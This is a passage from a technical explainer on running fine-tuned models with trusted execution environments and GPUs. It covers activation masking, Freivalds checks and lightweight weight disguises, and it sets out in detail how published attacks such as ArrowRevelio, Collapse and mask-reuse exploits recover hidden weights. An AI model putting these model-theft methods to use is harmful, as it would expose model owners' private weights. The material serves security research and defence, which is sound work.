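Language models already have a common method of fine-tuning that fits this kind of split. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix P unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes

y = xP + xAB.

P is an n × m matrix, A is n × r and B is r × m, where r is a small number called the rank. Training changes only A and B, which together are called an adapter. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a rank of 16, the adapter has 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in P. The GPU can compute xP on masked activations while the TEE computes xAB. In the earlier example, the company could put the downloadable model on the bank's GPU and keep only the adapter, trained on its contracts, in the TEE.

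*TEESlice* uses adapters as slices in this way. The α values are hard to train in such large models, so the owner removes the adapters whose weights have the smallest total absolute value. The paper says this protects large language models, but its main test uses Vision Transformers, which are image classifiers with a similar design. The adapters accounted for 0.089% of the computation on average, and the reported loss of accuracy was 0.235%. The test measured accuracy and computation but not resistance to theft.

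The only language model in either paper is BART, a fairly small one that Zhang and colleagues tested on three classification tasks. Stolen copies averaged 55.49%, compared with 56.05% for black-box copies and 81.46% for the unprotected model. This is encouraging, but classification results are weak evidence of how well a thief could imitate a model that writes paragraphs. A thief who knows the public base can train a new adapter on the model's answers without breaking into the TEE. An adapter has few weights, so this may take fewer examples than copying a whole model.

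The figure of 0.089% also leaves out most of what the TEE would have to do in a working system. The TEE must run the non-linear steps, as well as the attention step unless the owner finds a way to mask it. Masking adds little work when the GPU multiplies activations by fixed weights, because the mask's effect can be computed in advance. In attention, both factors depend on the user's text, so removing the masks takes as much work as the multiplication itself. *TEESlice* proposes replacing some attention steps with a simpler kind that multiplies activations only by weights. The owner would train a mixture of the two kinds, with a penalty that favours the simpler one, and then replace the ordinary attention where the model relied on it least. The paper warns that replacing all of it would greatly reduce the model's performance, and its experiments do not test partial replacement.

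### Systems that keep adapters in a TEE

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes LoRATEE (2025), a system that comes close to this design. LoRATEE serves many private adapters on one public language model. It runs the adapters and non-linear steps in a TEE, while a GPU multiplies masked activations by the public weights. To save time and memory, it loads adapters before it needs them and shares similar parts between them. But its designers tested it in SGX's simulation mode, which runs the enclave's code without the hardware protection, so the measured speeds may not hold on a real enclave.

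SecureInfer also keeps its adapters in an enclave, but much of what it protects alongside them is available to anyone with the public base model. It produced 8.44 tokens a second, compared with 17.40 on the GPU alone and 1.81 entirely inside the enclave. Nayan and colleagues also found that a large matrix used 4 to 5 joules on the GPU and an adapter used 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that a core with only the adapters would have much less work to do.

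Li and colleagues chose to put the public base and the private adapter together in one virtual machine protected by TDX, without a GPU, instead of splitting the model. The base was Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion weights, and the adapter extracted details such as location and price from conversations about hotels and restaurants. The adapter's owner checks the attestation before sending the key that decrypts the adapter, and the customer makes a separate check before sending any text. In 400 test conversations, the protected service gave output identical to that of the same model running without the service around it, and took about 1% longer. Both versions ran inside TDX, so the 1% doesn't include any slowdown from TDX itself.

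Li and colleagues also verify the public base before using it, because an adapter trained for one base gives different results on another. The same problem arises in a split system, where an attacker who controls the GPU could replace the base at any time, so the TEE has to keep checking the GPU's results.

### Models without a public backbone

This method protects only what the owner adds to a public model. That suits the company with the contracts, because a thief can already download the rest. A developer that trained its model from scratch has no public Pᵢ, so the private part Dᵢ equals Wᵢ and the TEE would have to hold the entire model.

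To use the method, such a developer would have to expose part of its secret. It could put its own pretrained model on the GPU as the backbone and hide only the later fine-tuning. Anyone who controlled the machine could then copy the pretrained model, so the developer should treat it as published. This approach makes sense for a company that has already released a base model and sells private versions of it. It would be a poor choice for a company whose most valuable asset is the base model, since a thief could fine-tune the stolen base for any purpose.

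The developer could instead publish a weaker model and train slices to make up the difference. The closest test of this is TEESlice's replacement of ResNet34 with a smaller public backbone. Accuracy fell by about four and a half percentage points on CIFAR100, although it rose on two of the other three datasets. A leading language model would presumably differ much more from anything its developer was willing to publish, so the slices would have to hold more of what the model had learned. They might then become too large for the TEE to run quickly.

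*LoREnc* (2026) deals with this harder case by treating the base model as secret too. It protects the base and its adapters together, without retraining either, using what it calls low-rank encryption. A thief can no longer download the base weights, so the defence depends on how well the encryption conceals them.

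## How can an untrusted processor do the heavy work without learning the secrets?

To compute y = xW, a GPU needs both the activations x and the weights W in some form. If either is secret, the TEE has to disguise it first and then correct the GPU's answer. Matrix multiplication is linear, meaning (x + r)W = xW + rW, so the TEE can work out how anything it adds to the input changes the output. Activations are fairly easy to hide this way, and the protection is close to perfect if the TEE does it properly. Weights are much harder to hide because the correction depends on the user's input, so the TEE can't prepare it in advance.

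### Masking the activations

Slalom masks the input of every matrix multiplication in four steps:

1. Before any input arrives, the TEE generates a list r of random numbers, as long as x, and computes rW.
2. When x arrives, the TEE sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU multiplies by W and returns (x + r)W.
4. The TEE subtracts rW, which leaves xW. It applies the non-linear function and uses a new r for the next layer.

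Suppose x = (3, 5), r = (10, 2), and W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The TEE sends x + r = (13, 7) to the GPU. The GPU returns (34, 54), since 13 × 1 + 7 × 3 = 34 and 13 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 54. The TEE has already computed rW = (16, 28), so it subtracts this from the GPU's result to get xW = (18, 26).

The GPU never receives (3, 5), but it must have all four numbers in W to do the multiplication. Masking hides the input but not the weights. That is enough for Slalom and TEESlice, but a design that puts private weights on the GPU must disguise them too.

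The TEE can use each r only once. If it masked two inputs with the same r, the GPU could subtract one message from the other and learn the difference between the inputs. The TEE can regenerate the masks from a short secret seed, so it doesn't need to store them. In Slalom, the TEE encrypts the precomputed products rW and keeps them in ordinary memory or on disk.

### Why the arithmetic uses integers modulo a prime

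With ordinary numbers, x + r reveals something about x. If r is a whole number between 0 and 99 and the GPU sees 103, then x must be at least 4. Choosing r from a wider range makes such clues rarer but causes rounding errors, because computers usually store activations as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 10,000,000 + 3.14159 comes out as 10,000,003, and subtracting 10,000,000 then gives 3 instead of 3.14159.

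Slalom avoids both problems by working with integers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. If p = 101 and the GPU receives 13, x could be 3 with r = 10, or 50 with r = 64, because 50 + 64 = 114, which leaves a remainder of 13. For each possible x, exactly one r gives 13. Since the TEE picks each r with equal probability, the 13 gives no information about x.

Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. Slalom's masks come from a pseudorandom generator, so they are not truly random, but Tramèr and Boneh prove that if the generator is secure, the GPU cannot feasibly determine which of two inputs the TEE is processing. Masking would work with any modulus, but the TEE's check on the GPU's answers requires a prime one.

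Slalom converts each weight and activation to an integer by multiplying it by 256 and rounding, so a weight of 0.7312 becomes 187. It uses p = 2²⁴ − 3, about 16.8 million, which is larger than any value the tested models produce. The TEE can therefore recover the true result exactly, because that result never wraps around, even though the masked numbers constantly do. Rounding reduced accuracy only slightly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG16 and from 76.9% to 76.4% for a 50-layer ResNet.

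In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss of accuracy by keeping a language model's numbers in floating-point form. Their TEE adds noise chosen for differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about an input from its noisy version. They calculate how large the rounding error can get and keep the noise small enough that it doesn't affect the model's answers. On two language models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, their system was more accurate and up to 43% faster than a version of Slalom adapted to language models. Unlike a one-time pad, which reveals nothing, differential privacy can let the GPU learn a limited amount about the input.

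### Preparing the masks

Computing rW takes as many multiplications as computing xW, so masking moves the TEE's work to before the input arrives without reducing the total. Tramèr and Boneh suggest masking for services that receive data at irregular intervals but need to process it quickly. Once the masks were ready, Slalom was 13 times as fast as the enclave alone on VGG16 and 5 times as fast on a version of MobileNet. The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, and the enclave's own work took up the rest.

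A language model needs new masks for every token in every layer. Saini and colleagues found that computing rW inside the TEE for one large matrix in each layer of Llama 3's 8-billion-weight version took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over 2 seconds per token for all 32 layers. Preparing masks for a thousand tokens would therefore take more than half an hour. The results for that one matrix in each layer would take up about half a megabyte per token, or half a gigabyte for the thousand tokens. The model's owner could prepare the masks and results on its own machines instead, but would then have to keep sending new ones to the device.

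As a shortcut, many designs prepare a few masks once, ten for example, and mix them in random proportions to make each new mask. The TEE can mix the ten stored products in the same proportions, which takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer. Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this reuse to recover the secrets.

### Checking the GPU's answers

An attacker who controls the GPU can also return wrong results. The TEE can catch nearly all of them with Freivalds' check, a method published in 1977 that takes a tiny fraction of the work of repeating the multiplication.

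The TEE secretly chooses a list s of random numbers and computes Ws in advance. When the GPU's answer comes back and the TEE has removed the mask, it compares two single numbers:

y · s and x · (Ws).

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. If y is xW, the two numbers are equal. In the example, let s = (2, 5). Then Ws = (12, 26), and x · (Ws) = 3 × 12 + 5 × 26 = 166. The correct answer (18, 26) also gives 18 × 2 + 26 × 5 = 166. If the GPU's error had changed the answer to (18, 27), the result would be 171 and the TEE would stop.

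Some wrong answers do pass. The answer (23, 24) also gives 166, because the errors of +5 and −2 cancel when multiplied by 2 and 5. But an attacker would have to know s to choose such errors deliberately. Let e be the list of errors in a wrong answer, so at least one entry of e is not zero. The check passes only if e · s = 0. Whatever the other entries of s are, only one value of the entry that multiplies this nonzero error makes the sum zero. (This holds because the modulus is prime; with other moduli, several values might work.) If the TEE picks each entry of s at random from N possible values, a wrong answer therefore passes with probability at most 1/N. Running the check k times with independent lists reduces that bound to 1/Nᵏ.

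Slalom checks each layer twice, drawing the entries of s from about a million possible values, so a wrong answer has less than one chance in a trillion of passing. For a network with 50 layers, the chance that any error gets through is below 1 in 22 billion. The TEE can reuse s because it never reveals s to the GPU.

For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs, one check takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the product. The check also saves memory, because the TEE can store s and Ws instead of W. In Slalom, this cut VGG16's memory use from 550 megabytes to 36, which is small enough to fit in the enclave. Adding the check to masking reduced the speedup for VGG16 from 13 times to 10.7.

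SOTER uses a different test, as does TSQP (2025), another system for protecting models on devices. Both mix the real inputs with test inputs for which the TEE already has the correct outputs, then check whether the GPU's outputs match. Saini and colleagues broke this test too, because both systems build their test inputs from a small fixed set.

### Why a random mask does not work for weights

The TEE could mask W as it masks the activations, but this would save it no work. It would choose a matrix R of random numbers, give the GPU W + R, and subtract xR from the GPU's answer to get xW. Zhou and colleagues say this would hide the weights well. But R is as large as W, so computing xR takes the TEE as much work as computing xW itself.

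When the TEE masks activations, it can compute rW before the user types anything. When it masks the weights with R, the correction xR depends on the input x, so the TEE has to compute it while the user waits. The TEE would also have to regenerate R each time or store it, and if it has room for R, it could store W instead.

Zhou and colleagues turn this into a condition that every scheme for hiding weights has to meet:

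cost(hiding) + cost(recovery) ≪ cost(XW).

Here X is the table of activations, with one row per token, and ≪ means "is much less than". Both terms on the left measure work done by the TEE. The condition rules out a disguise that changes every weight independently, which is why *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* describes most lightweight schemes as combinations of shuffling, scaling and simply structured masks.

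The computation needed to disguise the weights also limits how often the TEE can change its keys. Even multiplying each weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a single number takes 16.8 million multiplications, as many as processing one token with that matrix. The TEE can save work by reusing the disguised weights for thousands of tokens, but not if it disguises them again for each one.

### Four cheap disguises

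Zhou and colleagues found that the weight disguises in seven published systems all come from four building blocks. The same small example works for each block. It uses x = (3, 5) and a matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), so the correct answer is xW = (18, 26).

The TEE shuffles the columns of W into a secret order. If it swaps the two columns, the GPU has the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3) and returns (26, 18), which the TEE swaps back to (18, 26).

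**Scaling columns.** The TEE multiplies each column by a different secret number. If it uses 10 for the first column and 0.5 for the second, the GPU receives the rows (10, 1) and (30, 2) and returns (180, 13). The TEE then divides by 10 and 0.5 to get the correct result, (18, 26).

With a **sparse mask**, the TEE changes only a few of the weights. If it adds 7 to the top right weight, the GPU has the rows (1, 9) and (3, 4) and returns (18, 47). To undo the change, the TEE subtracts 3 × 7 = 21 from the second number.

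**Adding a low-rank mask.** The TEE adds a mask that changes every weight, but it builds the mask by multiplying two thin matrices, as LoRA does with its adapters. Here they are a column A = (1, 2) and a row (4, 3). Their product has the rows (4, 3) and (8, 6), so the GPU holds the masked weights (5, 5) and (11, 10) and returns (70, 65). The TEE can correct this without the full mask. It computes x · A = 13, multiplies the row by 13 to get (52, 39), and subtracts that from the GPU's result.

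The table gives the general formulas for m tokens and an n × n matrix W. Π is a permutation matrix, which shuffles columns. D has the scaling numbers d₁ to dₙ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. S is mostly zeros, and A and B are n × r matrices with a small rank r. The last column shows the recovery work for one token when n is 4,096.

| Disguise | What the GPU holds | How the TEE recovers XW | Cost of recovery | One token |
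|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting columns | WΠ | Put the output columns back in order | Copying mn numbers | 4,096 copies |
| Scaling columns | WD | Divide output column i by dᵢ | mn divisions | 4,096 divisions |
| Sparse mask | W + S | Subtract XS | m multiplications per non-zero entry of S | About 168,000 multiplications if S changes 1% of the weights |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ | Subtract (XA)Bᵀ | About 2mnr multiplications | 16,384 multiplications at rank 2 |
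| Fully random mask | W + R | Subtract XR | mn² multiplications | 16.8 million multiplications |

Most of the seven systems use only one of these blocks. TSQP scales columns, and SOTER multiplies each layer by a single secret number, the simplest kind of scaling. LoRO (2025) adds a low-rank mask, and NNSplitter (2023) adds a sparse mask that changes about 0.002% of the weights. Magnitude, which keeps the largest 1% of the weights in the TEE, also counts as a sparse mask, because replacing a weight is the same as adding a number to it. ArrowCloak (2025) combines shuffling, scaling and a low-rank mask.

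A designer might hope to make a much stronger disguise by using the same blocks again and again, but Zhou and colleagues prove that this doesn't help. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one shuffle, and two scalings to one scaling. Two sparse masks add up to a slightly less sparse one, and two low-rank masks to one of slightly higher rank. A mask also keeps its type if the TEE then scales or shuffles the columns. So every affordable combination of the four blocks reduces to

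(W + S + L)DΠ,

where L is a low-rank mask. An attack that works on this form works on any of the combinations, and Zhou and colleagues went on to find one.

A low operation count doesn't guarantee a fast system. Zhou and colleagues timed the disguises on one 768-by-768 matrix from BERT, a small language model, applied to 768 tokens. The GPU took about 0.25 milliseconds to do the multiplication. The TEE then took 0.9 milliseconds to undo scaling, 4.1 to undo a shuffle, 7.4 to remove a sparse mask, and between 3.1 and 9.5 to remove a low-rank mask of rank 1 to 4. Undoing a shuffle needs no arithmetic, yet it took more than four times as long as undoing scaling, presumably because moving numbers around in memory is slow. The TEE's side of the prototype ran in Python, so better software might narrow the gap with the GPU.

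Amulet, a system built by Mao and colleagues, uses the TEE less often, so it can use a disguise that would be too slow to undo after every layer. The TEE disguises the whole model once, while the device is idle, by multiplying each weight matrix on both sides by secret random matrices. The GPU then runs every layer on disguised activations. For each request, the TEE only has to disguise the input and restore the final output.

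Amulet has the GPU apply the non-linear steps to disguised numbers. To make this possible, it packs those numbers into larger matrices, which gives the GPU more work. On models up to the size of GPT-2, an early language model, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, but it was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the TEE.

### One transformer layer under TransLinkGuard

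*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) hides a transformer's weights by shuffling them and uses a mask to keep the shuffle secret. It mostly shuffles rows, while the example above shuffled columns, but Zhou and colleagues treat the two as equivalent.

If the rows of W are shuffled, the weights work only for someone who can put the input in the matching order. Swapping the rows of the same W gives the GPU (3, 4) and (1, 2). With the input in its normal order, (3, 5), the GPU computes (14, 22), which is wrong. With the input swapped too, (5, 3), it computes the correct answer, (18, 26), and the output doesn't need to be unshuffled.

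TransLinkGuard gives each layer its own secret order, which applies to the numbers that represent a token (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2). Call the order for the current layer π and the order for the next layer π′. The owner shuffles the weights before installing the model, and the TEE holds the orders. One layer then works like this:

1. **Attention.** The input arrives in order π. The rows of the first three attention matrices are in the same order, so the shuffles cancel and the GPU carries out attention on ordinary, unshuffled numbers. The columns of the attention block's last matrix are also in order π, so the output comes out shuffled again. The GPU adds it to the shuffled input and normalises the sum, which works because a list's average and spread don't depend on its order.
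2. **First feed-forward matrix.** The rows of this matrix are in order π too, so the shuffles cancel again. The GPU applies the non-linear function and gets a list of activations, a, in its normal order.
3. **Masking in the TEE.** The rows of the second feed-forward matrix, W₂, are in the next layer's order, π′. The GPU sends a to the TEE, which adds a fresh random mask m, shuffles the sum into order π′, and sends it back.
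4. **Second feed-forward matrix.** The GPU multiplies and gets aW₂ + mW₂.
5. **Unmasking in the TEE.** The TEE subtracts mW₂, which it or the owner has computed in advance, and shuffles the result into order π′. It does the same with the activations that bypassed the feed-forward matrices, adds the two lists and normalises the sum. The GPU receives the output in exactly the order that the next layer's weights require.

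This makes four crossings per layer. The mask is needed because the GPU computed a, so an attacker can already see every number in it. If the TEE only shuffled a and sent it back, the attacker could compare the two lists and work out the order. For example, if 8.31 entered the TEE at position 3 and left at position 1, that would reveal part of π′. With a new mask each time, the numbers the TEE returns no longer match those it received. The masking step is the same as in Slalom, but here it protects the secret order rather than the user's text. The GPU computes attention on unmasked numbers.

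For a 128-token input, Li and colleagues put the TEE's share of all operations at 0.0115% for Llama 2 and below 0.1% for each of the five models they tested. That count leaves out mW₂, the computationally heavy product that TransLinkGuard needs for every token. Accuracy on Llama 2 did not change, since shuffling alters no weight. Li and colleagues did not time the system on real hardware, but Saini and colleagues timed their own implementation for Llama 3. With fresh masks computed on the spot, the first word of an answer to a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds to appear. With a small stock of prepared masks it took 3.61 seconds, but Saini's team showed those masks to be insecure.

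The paper's formulas also leave the first layer's attention weights and the last layer's second feed-forward matrix unshuffled, and therefore exposed. The formulas use the normal order for the first layer and after the last layer so that text can enter and leave the model correctly.

Li and colleagues argue that nobody could guess a layer's order, because 4,096 numbers have 4,096! possible orders (4,096 × 4,095 × 4,094 and so on). They also tested two kinds of theft. In the first, the thief copied the shuffled weights and trained the copy on up to 1% of the original training data. Across five models and several tasks, these copies were on average 1.01 times as accurate as black-box copies. In the second, the thief knew how TransLinkGuard worked, kept most of the copied weights, and trained a replacement for the step that involves the TEE, which means relearning W₂ in every layer, about a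 third of the model's weights. On school mathematics problems, this copy of Llama 2 got 5.29% right, compared with 1.04% for a black-box copy and 42.68% for the original.

These tests show that the shuffled weights are a poor starting point for training if the thief uses them as they are. But shuffling moves the weights without changing them, so instead of guessing the order or training around it, a thief could try to work it out by comparing the weights with a public checkpoint. The thief didn't try this in either test.

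## Why have the cheap ways of disguising weights been broken?

A thief who has the public checkpoint can work out TransLinkGuard's secret column order, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Each shuffled column still resembles the public column it came from, so the thief can search for the closest match. With 4,096 columns, checking every shuffled column against every public one takes about 16.8 million comparisons, which a GPU can do quickly.

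In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues built an attack called ArrowMatch on this idea and proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which was broken about a year later. By September 2026, researchers had published attacks on all four of the computationally light building blocks (shuffling, scaling, sparse masks and low-rank masks), separately and in combination.

### Shuffling and scaling leave the direction alone

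A column of weights can be drawn as an arrow with a length and a direction. Scaling changes the arrow's length, and shuffling changes its place in the matrix. Neither one turns it. The usual measure of how closely two arrows a and b point the same way is their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the TEE multiplies b by a positive number d, then d appears both above and below the line and cancels out.

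Suppose the public checkpoint contains the columns (3, 4, 1) and (4, −3, 5), and fine-tuning has turned the first into (3.1, 4, 1). The TEE multiplies this private column by 10 and moves it to another position in the matrix, where the thief finds (31, 40, 10). Its cosine similarity is 0.9999 with the first public column and 0.15 with the second, so the thief can easily tell that it came from the first. Real columns have hundreds or thousands of entries, and unrelated columns of that length are usually nearly perpendicular, which makes the true match stand out even more.

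Wang and colleagues give two reasons why this works on real models. First, a fine-tuned model still depends on the general knowledge in the public weights, so fine-tuning barely changes the columns' directions. Second, designers chose operations that treat each column as a unit because those take little computation to undo. Among the earlier schemes they reviewed, only GroupCover (2024) hid the directions, and it required much more computation in the TEE.

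Matching reveals the order of the columns but not their original lengths. ArrowMatch takes the lengths from the public columns as a first estimate, then corrects them by training on a small number of the protected model's answers. Wang and colleagues tested it against five earlier schemes, using seven datasets and four models, including BERT, GPT-2 and the Vision Transformer (ViT). The disguises made almost no difference, since the stolen copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as black-box copies, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no protection at all.

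### ArrowCloak hides the directions behind one shared vector

ArrowCloak turns the arrows as well. Before shuffling the columns, it replaces each private column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and v is a secret vector that all the columns share. (ArrowCloak makes v by adding up the private columns in secret proportions.) The result is a low-rank mask, which the TEE can remove cheaply.

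In the example, let v be (0, 0, 20) and q be 5. The thief now sees (31, 40, 110), which is closer in direction to the wrong public column than to the right one:

| What the thief compares | Similarity to the right public column | Similarity to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled column, (31, 40, 10) | 0.9999 | 0.15 |
| ArrowCloak column, (31, 40, 110) | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| ArrowCloak column without its third entry, (31, 40) | 0.9999 | 0.02 |

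Wang and colleagues found that ArrowMatch did only about 10% better against ArrowCloak than against a model held entirely in the TEE. On a machine with SGX, running the model with ArrowCloak was 2.83 times faster than running the whole model in the enclave.

The last row of the table shows the mask's weakness. The mask affects only the third entry, so a thief who ignores that entry in every column can again match disguised columns to public ones. In a real matrix, v would not line up with a single entry, but the thief can do the equivalent by removing the part of each column, public or disguised, that points along v. To do this, the thief still needs to learn the direction of v, but nothing else.

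*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, published in August 2026, shows that the disguised matrix gives this direction away. The private columns point in many different directions, but all the masks lie along the same line, so together they produce by far the strongest pattern in the matrix. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds such patterns. The strength of this one is

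λ = |q̃|² |v|²,

where q̃ is the list of the numbers qᵢ with their average subtracted. Both factors grow with the number of columns n, the first because there is one qᵢ per column and the second because v is a sum of columns. So λ grows at least as fast as n². Let δ be the combined strength of everything that could distort the pattern. Under some mild conditions on the weights, the ratio δ/λ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and the angle θ between the estimated direction and the true one satisfies

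sin²θ ≤ 2δ/λ.

Wider matrices should therefore be easier to attack. In every protected layer of the BERT, GPT-2 and ViT models tested, δ/λ was below 0.0006 and the estimate was off by at most 0.032 degrees.

The attack, ArrowRevelio, removes this direction, matches the columns, and then estimates and undoes each column's scale and mask. It uses the public column only as a reference for these estimates. The weights it recovers come from the disguised private column, so they include nearly all the fine-tuning. The thief needs no answers from the protected model and no training data. On BERT, the attack took less than 12 seconds.

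ArrowRevelio matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns in six combinations of model and task. Three of these were classification tasks (SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive or negative):

| Model and task | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy gives the same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT on CIFAR100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT on SST-2 | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
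| GPT-2 on SST-2 | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

A copied model that outlines polyps in medical images agreed with its original 98.35% of the time. Copies of two image generators were less exact, scoring 0.61 and 0.85 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical. In the examples shown for one of them, the copy kept the main subject but changed details such as accessories and backgrounds. None of the language models was large by current standards.

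### The supposed link to a hard problem

Wang and colleagues had also argued that undoing ArrowCloak was as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography called learning with errors. In that problem, someone receives a table of random numbers A and a list b, and has to find the secret s in

b = As + e (mod q),

where e is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, this would be an ordinary set of linear equations. With them, nobody knows an efficient solution for suitable settings, and many encryption schemes based on mathematical objects called lattices depend on that.

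ArrowCloak's weights fit a similar equation. If P is the public matrix, W the private one, W̄ the disguised one and T the secret transformation that undoes the disguise, then

P = W̄T + (P − W).

Here P takes the place of b, W̄ of A, and T of s, while the change made by fine-tuning acts as the error.

But an easy problem can have the same form as a hard one. For example, factoring 1,000,000 is easy, even though factoring huge numbers is hard. To prove that ArrowCloak is at least as hard to break as learning with errors, Wang and colleagues would have had to show that any method for breaking ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors, but they only rewrote ArrowCloak in that problem's notation. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* treats this as enough to invalidate the argument, and also finds two problems with the equation.

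One problem is the rounding. Learning with errors uses whole numbers, so the argument multiplies all the weights by a large constant and rounds them. If the constant is 256, the equation 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 512 × 768 = 1,536, which is false because the left side equals 393,216. The left side has been multiplied by 256 twice and the right side only once. The published argument includes no step to fix this.

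The hard problem also requires A to be uniformly random and the errors to be independent of it, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights. Wang and colleagues checked only the errors, by testing whether the changes from fine-tuning followed a bell curve and were spread widely enough. In the later experiments, the changes followed a bell curve in all 73 protected layers of BERT but in none of the 128 layers of either image generator. BERT also passed the test for spread in every layer, but ArrowRevelio still matched 100% of its columns.

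Chiang and colleagues had criticised the same argument a few weeks earlier in *MOSAIC*, a preprint released on 31 July 2026. They pointed out that an observer can tell the real results from those produced when fresh random noise replaces the fine-tuning changes. This is a flaw in the proof, but it does not by itself let an attacker recover any weights.

### Using more shared vectors

If one shared vector is too easy to find, ArrowCloak could use several and mix them differently for each column. The number of vectors is the mask's rank, r. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* tests this on BERT, using columns with 768 dimensions available for masking. The last column of the table compares operation counts, not measured times, for the TEE's correction work and for doing all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

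| Rank of the mask | Columns matched | Copy agrees with the original | TEE's correction work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

Even at rank 512, the thief could work out the rank and match nearly all the columns, because the mask left 256 dimensions untouched. The copy still got worse, because the thief cannot separate the private weights from the mask in the masked dimensions. The reconstruction uses the public weights there instead and loses the fine-tuning in those dimensions, which make up two thirds of the total at rank 512.

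SST-2 has only two possible answers, so 48.05% agreement is about what guessing would give. But at that rank, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. Rank 256 halves that work, but the thief's copy still agrees with the protected model about three quarters of the time. A thief might improve that copy by training it further on the protected model's answers, which ArrowRevelio doesn't do.

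### Collapse and the cost of changing keys

ArrowRevelio targets ArrowCloak. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, which works on every combination of the four building blocks. The weakness common to all these combinations is that the columns never mix. Each disguised column comes from a single private column, and most of that column's direction survives:

- Shuffling and scaling don't affect the direction at all.
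- A sparse mask changes too few entries to turn a column much. NNSplitter changes roughly 340 entries in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, so most columns stay exactly as they were.
- A low-rank mask affects only r dimensions and leaves the rest of each column exposed.

The attacker in Zhou and colleagues' tests has the public checkpoint and labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training data. The attacker also records the disguised weights each time the TEE changes its keys. With these disguises, changing the keys helps the attacker learn more, although designers do it to stop an attacker from building up knowledge about any one set.

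Suppose the thief takes k columns from one disguised version of a matrix and k from another. If both sets come from the same k private columns, together they span only k + 2r dimensions, k for the private columns and r for each of the two masks. If s of the private columns differ, they span k + s + 2r. The thief can therefore match columns between versions by counting dimensions, without using the public checkpoint. Comparing versions also reveals what each low-rank mask hides, which is the part of each column that lies in the mask's r dimensions. After a change of keys, the new mask covers different dimensions, so the previously hidden part becomes visible. Four versions are enough for the thief to remove the masks completely and recover the fine-tuning that a single version would have kept hidden.

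Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing keys more often can make a model easier to steal. Keeping the same keys doesn't protect it either, because ArrowRevelio needs only one version of the weights.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on BERT, ViT and two versions of the openly published language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. ViT classified photographs, and the other three each did three text classification tasks, making ten combinations of model and task. The table gives the average accuracy of the stolen copies.

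| Disguise | Copy trained from the disguised weights as they were | Copy made with Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.61% | 90.54% |
| LoRO | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| TSQP | 40.46% | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.04% | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | 40.97% | 90.33% |
| All four blocks together | 39.69% | 89.97% |

A black-box copy averaged 62.51%, and an unprotected model averaged 91.11%. The Collapse copy was within three percentage points of the unprotected model in all 60 tests.

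The middle column of the table helps explain why the designers thought their schemes were safe. A thief who trains a copy directly from the disguised weights does worse than one who ignores them and starts from the public checkpoint. The first of the two thefts in TransLinkGuard's own evaluation started from the disguised weights. It showed that the weights were useless while disguised, but not that they were hard to restore.

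Zhou and colleagues ran each combination once and tested only the weight transformations, not the complete systems. They kept the sparse mask the same whenever the other keys changed. They describe how to adapt the attack to a changing mask but don't report results for that version. All the tasks were classification, so the results don't show how well a stolen model would generate text.

### Random masks from a small stock

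The three attacks so far all target the disguised weights. In February 2026, Saini and colleagues published an attack on the masks that hide activations. It exploits the reuse of masks, which tempts designers because it is faster. In the Llama 3 timings, the first word took 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds with a small prepared stock. With eight requests running at once, the system produced 0.5 tokens a second with fresh masks and 18.6 with the stock.

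A mixture of a few fixed masks isn't very random. Suppose there is only one mask, (1, 2), and each time the TEE multiplies it by a new random number and adds the result to the activations. If the activations are (3, 5) and the random number is 4, the GPU receives (7, 13). If the number is 10, it receives (13, 25). In both cases, twice the first entry minus the second is 1, the same as for the original activations. The mask has no effect on that combination, so an attacker who controls the GPU learns something about the activations however the TEE picks its random number.

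The same happens with a larger stock. If the TEE mixes K stored masks n₁ to n_K in random proportions αᵢ, each new mask is

m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_K n_K,

and all of them lie in the same K-dimensional space. In the layer that Saini and colleagues attacked, the masked list has 14,336 entries. With ten stored masks, 14,326 independent combinations of those entries are unaffected by any mask the TEE can make. An attacker who has seen enough masks can work out which combinations these are, and use them to cancel the masks.

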